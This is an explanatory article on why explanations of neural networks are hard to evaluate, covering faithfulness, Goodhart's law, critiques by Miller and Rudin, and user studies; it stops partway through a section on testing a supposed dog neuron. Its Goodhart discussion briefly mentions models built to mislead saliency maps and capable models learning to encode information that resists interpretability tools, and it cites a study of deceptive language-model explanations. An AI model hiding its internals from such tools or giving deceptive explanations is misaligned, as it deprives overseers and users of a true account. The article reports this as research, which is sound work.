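# Why explanations of neural networks are hard to evaluate: cherry-picking, best-case results and Goodhart's law

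## What does it mean to evaluate an explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum (in many networks, one that turns every negative number into zero). The result is the neuron's activation. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each label, such as "dog" or "cat". A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word.

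Training sets a neural network's weights automatically, adjusting them gradually over a huge number of examples until the outputs are good. A large model has billions of weights, and an engineer can inspect every weight and activation and still not know why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog". Interpretability research tries to explain how machine-learning models produce their outputs. Evaluating an explanation means, first of all, asking whether it is right about the model, which is much harder to find out than whether it is clear, useful or convincing.

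### The kinds of explanation

A saliency map explains a single output by marking the parts of the input that mattered most to it. For an image classifier, it looks like a heat-map over the picture. A common method calculates how much the score for the chosen label would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the pixels with the largest values. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that such a map can identify influential regions without showing how the network represents them or uses them from layer to layer. They add that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction.

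A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property. But the network may not use this information, since later layers can ignore it. The probe may also be relying on something correlated with the property, such as how common a word is.

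Another approach is to describe in words what a neuron does, such as "active on the names of cities". Usually, a person or a language model collects the inputs on which the neuron is most active and looks for what they have in common. To score the description, a person or a language model then uses it to predict where the neuron will be active in new text. Many neurons are hard to describe this way because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and no short phrase covers them all.

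Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because of polysemantic neurons. The idea behind them, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if only a few concepts are present at a time, because each concept can have its own pattern of activity across many neurons. An SAE is a small second network that takes the activations *h* from one layer and rewrites them as a long list of numbers *z*, called latents, nearly all of them zero. From that list it then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* of the original activations. In a common version, training minimises

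‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · Σ|*zᵢ*|

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises latents for being active, and λ sets the balance between them. The hope is that each latent will stand for one concept. Nothing in the formula mentions concepts, however, and someone still has to work out what each latent means.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. A well-known one continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, a small language model predicts C using two components. One copies information about each word into the next position, so C's position holds information about B. At the second B, the other component finds that position and predicts C. The standard way to test a claim like this is to intervene. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues,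 2025) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is", replaces some of its activations with those from "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the replaced activations matter to the difference between the two answers. The test does not show how the model handles what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

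### Why there is usually no ground truth

Researchers evaluate an image classifier by comparing its labels with the correct labels, or ground truth. Explanations of trained networks almost never have a ground truth, because training produces weights but no account of what they do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation is true to the model, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can assemble a set of correct explanations to compare new ones against.

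The exceptions are networks that researchers build themselves. They can set the weights of a toy network by hand, or compile a simple program into weights, and then check whether an interpretability method recovers the program. Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested an automatic circuit-finding tool on such a model in 2023. This is the cleanest check available, but it only works for networks simple enough for someone to write. Sharkey and colleagues warn that if researchers study only small toy models, they may develop methods that do not work on realistic ones.

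Complete access to a small trained network does not help much either. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining the elements of a set, such as adding hours on a clock. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. All three teams could inspect and alter every number in the networks. Barez and colleagues conclude that a mechanistic finding is the best explanation that current evidence supports, and they leave open whether such explanations have an objective ground truth.

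### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without ground truth, researchers can easily end up judging an explanation by how good it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers had often conflated the two.

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with an extra component that writes a sentence explaining each decision and was trained on explanations written by humans. Suppose the model turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the people who wrote the training explanations always talked about income and debt. The component will produce a sensible sentence about income and debt, because it has learned what a person would say and nothing in its training ties the sentence to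 the computation that led to the refusal. They think such an explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning.

They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude both human judgement of quality and "correct" answers supplied by human annotators. If a classifier recognises dogs by the grass they stand on, for example, a saliency map that highlights the grass is faithful. But an annotator who has marked the dog as the right region will count that map as a mistake.

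Only indirect tests remain, and they rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three behind the tests then in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar outputs, so explanations should not change much when the input barely changes. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently, which justifies deleting the words an explanation highlights to see whether the answer changes. None of these assumptions is safe. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms, which contradicts the first, and Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the third.

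The tests are also better at refuting faithfulness than at confirming it. One counterexample shows that a method is not perfectly faithful, and because every explanation simplifies the model, a counterexample can nearly always be found. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. This is sensible, but it requires a scale for faithfulness, which researchers have been slow to develop. Six years after this proposal, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes researchers as relying on different proxies, each with its own assumptions, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

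### Three levels of evaluation

The most widely used classification of ways to test an explanation comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that much of the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Two years later, the computer scientist Tim Miller made the same complaint about researchers' reliance on intuition. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, from the most realistic and expensive to the cheapest.

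Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease, researchers count the errors doctors make when diagnosing patients with and without the explanation. Similarly, researchers can test a homework-hint system by checking whether students score better after using it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using as a baseline how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

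Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but it uses simpler tasks so that lay volunteers can replace scarce experts. In a forced choice, for example, the volunteer picks the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, the volunteer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the volunteer says what change to the input would have changed the output. An explanation that is merely appealing is less likely to succeed in the simulation tasks than in the forced choice, because the volunteer's answer has to match what the model does.

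Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers compute a quantity as a proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of terms in a model or the sparsity of a set of latents. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. Most of the scores that researchers now report for SAEs and circuits are functionally grounded. The automated score for written descriptions is too, in effect, because it is forward simulation with a language model in place of the human volunteer.

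An explanation can pass a test at the realistic end of this scale and still misdescribe the model, so these application-grounded tests are not the best standard for every purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon find highlighted content words more convincing, trust the model more when they see them, and make better decisions. The system passes the test, but every highlight is false as an account of what the model relied on. Any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will have some of this effect.

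The example is not a reason to avoid testing on real tasks when the aim is better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that an evaluation match the claimed contribution, so an improvement in diagnosis supports a claim about diagnosis but not, on its own, a claim about the network's reasoning. They also say that the links between levels are missing. They consider it an open problem which computable quantities predict success in which applications. They suggest building a large table of real tasks against methods, filling each cell with measured performance, and looking for the factors that explain the pattern. They expect this to be expensive because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

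### Goodhart's law

Every test so far measures something other than faithfulness, and researchers choose and tune methods by the results. Goodhart's law describes this situation. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In all of them, someone cares about a goal *G*, can see only a metric *M*, and favours whatever has a high *M*.

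Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If *M* equals *G* plus a random error, choosing the option with the highest *M* favors both high *G* and a large positive error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In interpretability, a benchmark might score 100 explanation methods, each with a true quality *Q* that nobody can observe. The reported score is *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* and the error *E* are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

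The variances add, so *S* has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, and the winning score is therefore about 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so a method with score *s* has an expected quality of *s*/2. The winner's expected quality is about 1.8, and luck accounts for the rest. The same arithmetic for other numbers of methods gives:

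| Methods compared | Average winning score | Expected quality of the winner | Average quality of the truly best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Choosing by score still helps in this example, since a method picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. But the winning score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, and the absolute gap grows with the number of candidates. A noisier benchmark raises the winning score but lowers the winner's expected quality. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best of 100 methods scores about 5.6, and its expected quality drops to about 1.1.

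Assuming normally distributed error is also optimistic, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. When the tail is long, optimizing the measure further can become useless for the goal or harm it. It can become useless, for example, if one method in a few hundred gets an enormous score through a quirk of the benchmark. That method will rank at the top, and its score will carry almost no information about its quality.

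In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but selection pushes beyond that range. Sparsity in SAEs is an example. Within limits, a decomposition with few active latents is easier to read than one with many. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this relation breaks down under enough optimisation pressure. In the extreme case they describe, a very large and very sparse dictionary lets the SAE assign one latent to each data point. This decomposition is as sparse as possible but explains nothing, because it only lists the inputs.

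Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a metric and the action itself breaks the metric's connection with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when developers train a language model extensively to score well with an automatic judge of its answers, gives an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but training a model to write longer answers does not make it more informative. Something similar seems to have happened when researchers tried to make networks readable by training them to have interpretable activations from the start, for example with activation functions that leave few neurons active. They hoped each neuron would then represent one concept. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many such attempts reduced performance and also let superposition "sneak through", meaning that the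 activations took the required form but concepts stayed mixed together.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. An adversary can train a model, or slightly alter an input, so that a saliency method produces whatever map the adversary wants, and researchers have deliberately built models that yield misleading pictures of what their neurons detect. Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König have replied that such constructed cases differ greatly from real interpretability problems and do not truly undermine saliency maps. Their reply is fair for a developer debugging their own model, but weaker for an outside audit, where the company under inspection may have a reason to prefer one map to another. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models could themselves learn to encode information in ways that resist known interpretability tools.

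### The missing standard

A field can work with imperfect measures if its researchers agree on which ones to use and know how each can fail. Interpretability has not reached that point. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit organisations, wrote that the field still lacked sufficiently thoughtful answers about how to grade success, which goals to pursue and how to define interpretability.

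The survey by Barez and colleagues also reports that widely accepted standards are lacking and that results are hard to compare because each family of methods has its own metrics. Researchers assess sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, and circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, even though people use both to steer what a model does.

In the survey, Barez and colleagues propose reporting five things together. Two concern causes: whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions, and whether the components it identifies are necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour. The others are how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the finding holds when the random seed or wording changes, and whether people can use the explanation to predict or repair the model. Reporting all five would make it harder to show only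 the favourable results. They concede that their metrics are not uniquely correct, that the full set may require too many resources for large studies, and that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis.

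## What did Miller, Rudin and other critics object to?

The lack of an agreed standard is an old complaint. Two of its most cited versions appeared in journals in 2019, after circulating as drafts. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers design explanations without finding out what people want from them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations, made after training for models that people cannot read directly, misdescribe those models even when people like the explanations. Later authors often cite the two together, but an explanation that meets Miller's standard can still fail Rudin's.

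### What people want from an explanation

Miller writes that most work on explainable AI relies only on the researchers' intuition of what makes an explanation good. These researchers understand the models better than anyone, which makes them poor judges of what a lay user will find helpful. He had made the same point in 2017 with two colleagues, in a short paper that borrowed the software designer Alan Cooper's phrase "the inmates running the asylum". In a small sample of papers, they found that explainable AI researchers typically did not cite or build on social science research on explanation. For the longer paper, Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that explanations between people are contrastive, selective and social, and that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities.

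Explanations are contrastive because someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. His example is a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. In his simplified table, spiders have eight legs while beetles and flies have six, and beetles have two eyes while flies have five. If a user asks why the program chose "beetle" and not "spider", the six legs are a good answer. If the user was expecting "fly", the legs don't distinguish the two, and the program should mention the eyes. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer only has to find a difference between two cases. But people often leave the foil unspoken, which makes this difficult for a program.

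People also expect an explainer to pick out one or two causes. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger needed both a faulty seal and oxygen in the atmosphere. The seal seems the better explanation, although the oxygen is the more certain cause, because every shuttle launches into oxygen and the explainer assumes the listener knows this. People find probabilities less satisfying than causes. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%, because she wants a cause, preferably one that concerns her own paper.

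All this describes which explanations people accept, which is an unreliable guide to which ones are true. Miller recounts an experiment in which Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred to explain her symptoms by pregnancy alone than by three separate causes, namely that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. That could be good reasoning, since three unrelated causes are usually less likely to occur together than one is to occur alone. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which she told some participants how common each disease was, and the combination of diseases was more probable than the single disease. Participants still leaned towards the single disease, though less strongly, and chose the combination only when it was much more likely.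 Anyone who asks people to rate explanations of a neural network should expect the same preference for simple explanations, including false ones.

Miller sees possible uses for this preference as well as a risk of error. If the purpose of an explanation is to create trust, he writes, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving them its true cause. He adds that it may even be better to offer a less likely but more convincing explanation "if we want them to act in some positive way". Elsewhere he says that a good explanation must be true, but in a footnote he counts a fact as meeting that condition if the listener considers it likely. He also defines an account that shows why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system reached it, as a justification rather than an explanation. He seems to overlook that distinction when he writes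 about trust.

Miller worries less about whether an explanation is true because he assumes that somebody already knows what caused the decision. He writes that finding the causes is in many cases the easiest part, because they are "well understood, formalised, and accessible". This assumption is reasonable for a program that follows a table of legs and eyes, but it fails for a trained neural network, because researchers with access to every weight can still disagree about what the network computes.

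### Whether the explanation is true of the model

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes about decisions that can ruin someone's life, such as those about parole or medical treatment. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce most of the predictions of the original, which she calls a black box. If the second model matched the black box completely, she argues, the two would be equal and nobody would need the original. Any explanation worth having must therefore differ from the black box in some cases, and in those cases it is wrong. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell whether his case is among them.

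More importantly, she argues that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Suppose a model predicts a new arrest for everyone with more than three prior offences and receives no information about race. In one town, 90 of the 100 people in racial group A have that many prior offences, but only 10 of the 100 in group B do. A rule that predicts arrest for everyone in group A and no one in group B then agrees with the model on 90 people in each group, or 90% of the total. The rule predicts the model's outputs fairly well, but it is wrong about how the model works for all 200 people, because the model never uses race.

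Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race was still associated with them after controlling for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and fitting a linear model to it can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. Rudin claims only that COMPAS may not depend on race, because the company keeps the formula secret. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's best-known result, which is that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label. That result compares scores with what people later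 did, so it requires no assumptions about how COMPAS works.

Rudin's example for images is a photograph of a Siberian husky. The saliency map showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Rudin expects this to happen often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. Researchers demonstrating a method commonly show only the map for the correct label. Readers see an outlined dog beside the word "husky" and assume that the network recognised the dog, although the map could look just as good for a network that is always wrong. The map doesn't show why the network chose the label "husky" over "flute", so it lacks what Miller calls a foil, which both critics want explanations to include.

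Rudin proposes calling such approximations summaries or trends instead of explanations. This is good advice for a model like ProPublica's, but her argument that explanations "must be wrong" applies only to an explanation that tries to stand in for the whole model. A narrower claim, for example that a lending model ignores the applicant's age, can be exactly true without reproducing the model. Most claims about neurons and circuits are narrow in this way, so her argument does not show that they must be wrong, though they may well be.

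Another reply, the philosopher Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), compares post-hoc explanations to the idealised models of science, which misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points with no size, yet correctly relates pressure to temperature in ordinary conditions. The comparison is fair, but physicists have measured real gases and know roughly at what pressures the law breaks down. Users of a saliency map or a simplified model rarely have similar measurements of where it fails. Without them, knowing that an explanation is an idealisation is not enough to decide whether to believe it in a particular case.

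The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm defended unexplained models in *Science* in 2019, arguing that black boxes are acceptable where a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, and where they give the best results. Her first point hardly conflicts with Rudin's argument, which is mainly about high-stakes decisions and finding faults in models. In one example of such a fault, John Zech and colleagues noticed that a network for reading chest x-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of x-ray machine and not the state of the patient's lungs. Rudin concedes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have brought the problem to light. If so, an imperfect explanation can reveal a fault, though failing to find one this way would prove very little.

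### Models that people can read

Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models predict less accurately, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests. Many people accept black boxes because they believe it. She recommends training an inherently interpretable model from the start. The model then serves as its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent it.

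She illustrates this with CORELS, an algorithm that searches for a short list of if-then rules. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, perhaps until the end of the universe on a laptop, so CORELS uses mathematical theorems to rule out most of them without trying them. On data from Broward County in Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. This fits on an index card, and Rudin reports that on the Broward data its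 error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

The comparison is a strong argument against selling courts a secret formula, but it is less relevant to neural networks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if its owner, Equivant, published it. Equivant said in 2018 that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the remaining questions concern a person's needs. COMPAS is opaque mainly because Equivant keeps it secret, whereas a network with billions of weights would still be opaque if its owner published all of them.

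Rudin also argues that simple and accurate models should often exist. Because data sets are finite, many models with different inner workings can fit the same data about equally well. The models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable form what she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that simpler functions can approximate closely, and it can then contain those simpler functions too. As evidence that such sets are often large, she points out that very different algorithms tend to reach similar accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. In a 2018 competition to build a black box for credit scoring and then explain it, interpretable models did just as well, and one of them won a prize.

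Rudin's argument is probabilistic, and she says she suspects that large Rashomon sets are common in practice. They are most plausible where the data leave much unsettled, as in predicting an arrest two years ahead from a criminal record. They are less plausible for photographs or text, where deep networks have beaten simpler models by wide margins. A large Rashomon set would also support her earlier objection. If many models with different reasoning make nearly the same predictions, matching one model's predictions is weak evidence that an explanation describes that model's reasoning.

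A short list of rules about pixels would make no sense, so for images Rudin's group built prototype networks, which imitate how a bird expert points at parts of a picture. During training, the network chooses small patches of training photographs as prototypes for each species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how similar each part is to each prototype, multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for every species. The user sees the matched patches side by side. According to Rudin, these explanations "are the actual computations of the model", and the networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones from which her colleagues derived them.

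Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues tested the matches in 2021, in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* After they changed a photograph too slightly for people to notice, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's belly. They also trained a network on data in which some photographs had been compressed as JPEGs, which discards fine detail to save space. The compressed and uncompressed versions of a photograph look alike to a person, but the network could rate the same spot in the two versions as quite different. Compression is more worrying for everyday use than the manipulated photographs, because collections of images often mix files of different quality, while somebody has to design the manipulation.

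The explanation in these cases is faithful in Rudin's sense, because the score does come from the weighted similarities, but the user misreads it. The network calculates those similarities from the activations of an ordinary deep network beneath the prototype layer, and nobody can interpret that part. When the user sees two patches side by side and concludes that "this head looks like that head", they are guessing what the activations encode. An inherently interpretable layer therefore leaves less to interpret, but researchers still need to test the user's guess.

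### Lipton, Krishnan and a disputed citation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (not the philosopher Peter Lipton) had made the more basic complaint that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and meant different things by it. Some meant that a person could work through the model's calculation, and others meant that the model came with a readable account afterwards. Lipton was less confident than Rudin in simple models, because a linear model with many engineered features can be as hard to follow as a neural network. He also warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to please people may end up with plausible but misleading ones, whether or not they intend to.

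In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned the demand for interpretability itself. She argued that the concept is too unclear to be useful and that people who ask for it usually want something else, such as a decision process that does not discriminate. They can often pursue that aim directly, for instance by checking a lender's decisions for bias, without examining the inside of the model. This works where someone can measure the outcome that matters, but it offers little to researchers who want to know what the network computes or who worry about behaviour that has not yet appeared in any test.

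Later authors have cited Lipton, Miller and Rudin to support the charge that interpretability researchers treat hypotheses as conclusions. Of the three, Miller supports it least. He accuses researchers of relying on intuition about what makes a good explanation for lay users, and he says almost nothing about false claims about a network's inner workings. Rudin comes closer with her example of ProPublica, which fitted one model to another and then stated what the original depended on. But her general complaint is that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful, which would be true even if everyone presented them as tentative.

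Lipton's 2016 paper is mainly about undefined terms. The best support for the charge that hypotheses are treated as conclusions comes from *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which he wrote with Jacob Steinhardt in 2018. They criticise machine-learning researchers for failing to distinguish explanation from speculation. Their main example is batch normalisation, a popular way of speeding up training. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing what they called internal covariate shift, and other researchers repeated this as fact although nobody had properly shown it. But the example concerns why a training method works, and Lipton and Steinhardt were criticising machine learning as a whole, not interpretability research in particular.

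### Persuasion in recent user studies

Miller's findings could lead developers to judge explanations by how people respond to them, which may select for explanations that merely persuade. Recent experiments have tried to gauge this danger. One way is to use a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no information. The idea goes back to 1978, when the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the favour was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason.

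In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. In ten practice rounds, a third saw the right answer with a useful explanation, for example that people with long lifespans should wait because their monthly payments will be higher. Another third saw the right answer with an empty explanation, for example that waiting until 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The rest saw only the right answer. Everyone then chose ages for ten new scenarios without help. People who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.0025). The difference between useful explanations and none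 was not (p = 0.073), although people who had seen useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses.

Shymanski and colleagues report that users found empty and useful explanations equally satisfying. Their data support this for only one of the three scales they used, satisfaction with the AI agent, where the averages were equal to within half a point out of seven. Two of the three statements on that scale were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it, which is a poor measure of whether they noticed that its explanations were empty. Ratings of how much the explanations had helped tended to be higher for the useful ones. That difference could have been due to chance, but it was too large for the ratings to count as equal. A satisfaction survey can therefore miss a difference that a test reveals, but these results don't show that people cannot tell a useful explanation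 from an empty one.

Explanations do not always increase trust, either. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers of high, middling and very low accuracy with more faithful explanations, less faithful ones or none. Adding an explanation never increased the trust people reported. It reduced their trust in the most accurate classifier and made no difference for the least accurate one.

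The evidence from language models is more mixed than it first seemed. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. They gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out in a grid of shapes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either written or a heat-map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer, at 3.61 out of 5, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

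Cohen and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the same kind of puzzle, comparing different groups of people. They chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and counted how often people corrected it when it was wrong. People did so 16.2% of the time when they saw written explanations, and 37.5% when they saw the probability that the AI gave to each option. In the first version of the paper, *The Persuasion Paradox* (April 2026), they called the differences between groups significant (p < 0.001) and concluded that written explanations can strengthen people's reliance on AI without improving their joint performance, and sometimes while harming it. In the August 2026 revision, the p-value for the same comparison is 0.055. They dropped the title and the general claim, and now conclude that the best form of support depends on the task.

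A third experiment gave them good reason to, because written explanations helped a great deal when the task itself was verbal. In this experiment, 80 people answered logical-reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test, and the AI was again right on six out of ten:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
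|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Overall accuracy is 0.6 times the first percentage plus 0.4 times the second. Someone who copied the AI every time would score 60%, and only the people given a language model's explanations beat that. They agreed with the AI more and caught more of its mistakes, which persuasion alone would not produce. Each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues print identical test statistics for accuracy and corrections, so one is probably a copying error. Even so, the group with the language model's explanations led the next-best group by 17 points, which is hard to dismiss.

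In their April version, Cohen and colleagues suggested that the difference between tasks comes from the form of the explanation. People can check each step of a written argument about a written question, but in a visual puzzle they first have to translate sentences into shapes. If so, the explanations helped because they were arguments about the question, whether or not they described the model's reasoning. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such texts are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output, but that they can still encourage critical thinking. The result on the law-school questions fits his view well.

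Persuasive explanations do the most harm when the AI is wrong and people can't easily check it. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Explanations would still improve accuracy overall unless they lowered it by more than about 17 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but an average gain can hide harm to the patients whose cases the AI gets wrong. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a trial in which people screened entries to a social-impact competition. The AI's recommendations improved their decisions, and adding a written explanation made people follow the recommendations more often without improving decisions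 further.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. In that setting, a developer who selected the explanations that changed the most minds would keep the deceptive ones.

Miller has since moved away from the idea that an AI should recommend something and then explain it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposed "evaluative AI". A doctor would name the diagnoses she is considering, and the system would give evidence for and against each one without recommending any. This leaves her less to accept or reject wholesale and should reduce the danger of persuasion. But the evidence still has to reflect what the model used. If the system points to a shadow on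 the lung when its pneumonia score came from the word "portable", she will be weighing evidence that played no part in the score.

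## When is an interpretation only a hypothesis?

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) say that treating hypotheses as conclusions is a pervasive mistake among interpretability researchers. Their survey, *Toward Transparent AI*, covers more than 300 works, mostly on the internal parts of neural networks, and they write that a great many researchers only inspected the results of their method. In their example, someone looks at a picture of what excites a neuron, says "this looks like X", and concludes that the neuron detects X. The picture is a reason to suspect this, but it doesn't show that "X" describes the neuron completely or faithfully.

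### Testing a supposed dog neuron

Suppose the neuron belongs to an image classifier and X is a dog. Researchers usually get the picture either by searching a collection for the photographs that activate the neuron most, or by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activation is as high as possible. If snouts and floppy ears appear, the researchers have learned that some dog-like image activates the neuron strongly. But the neuron might also respond to cats or shaggy carpets, and the classifier might not use its output.

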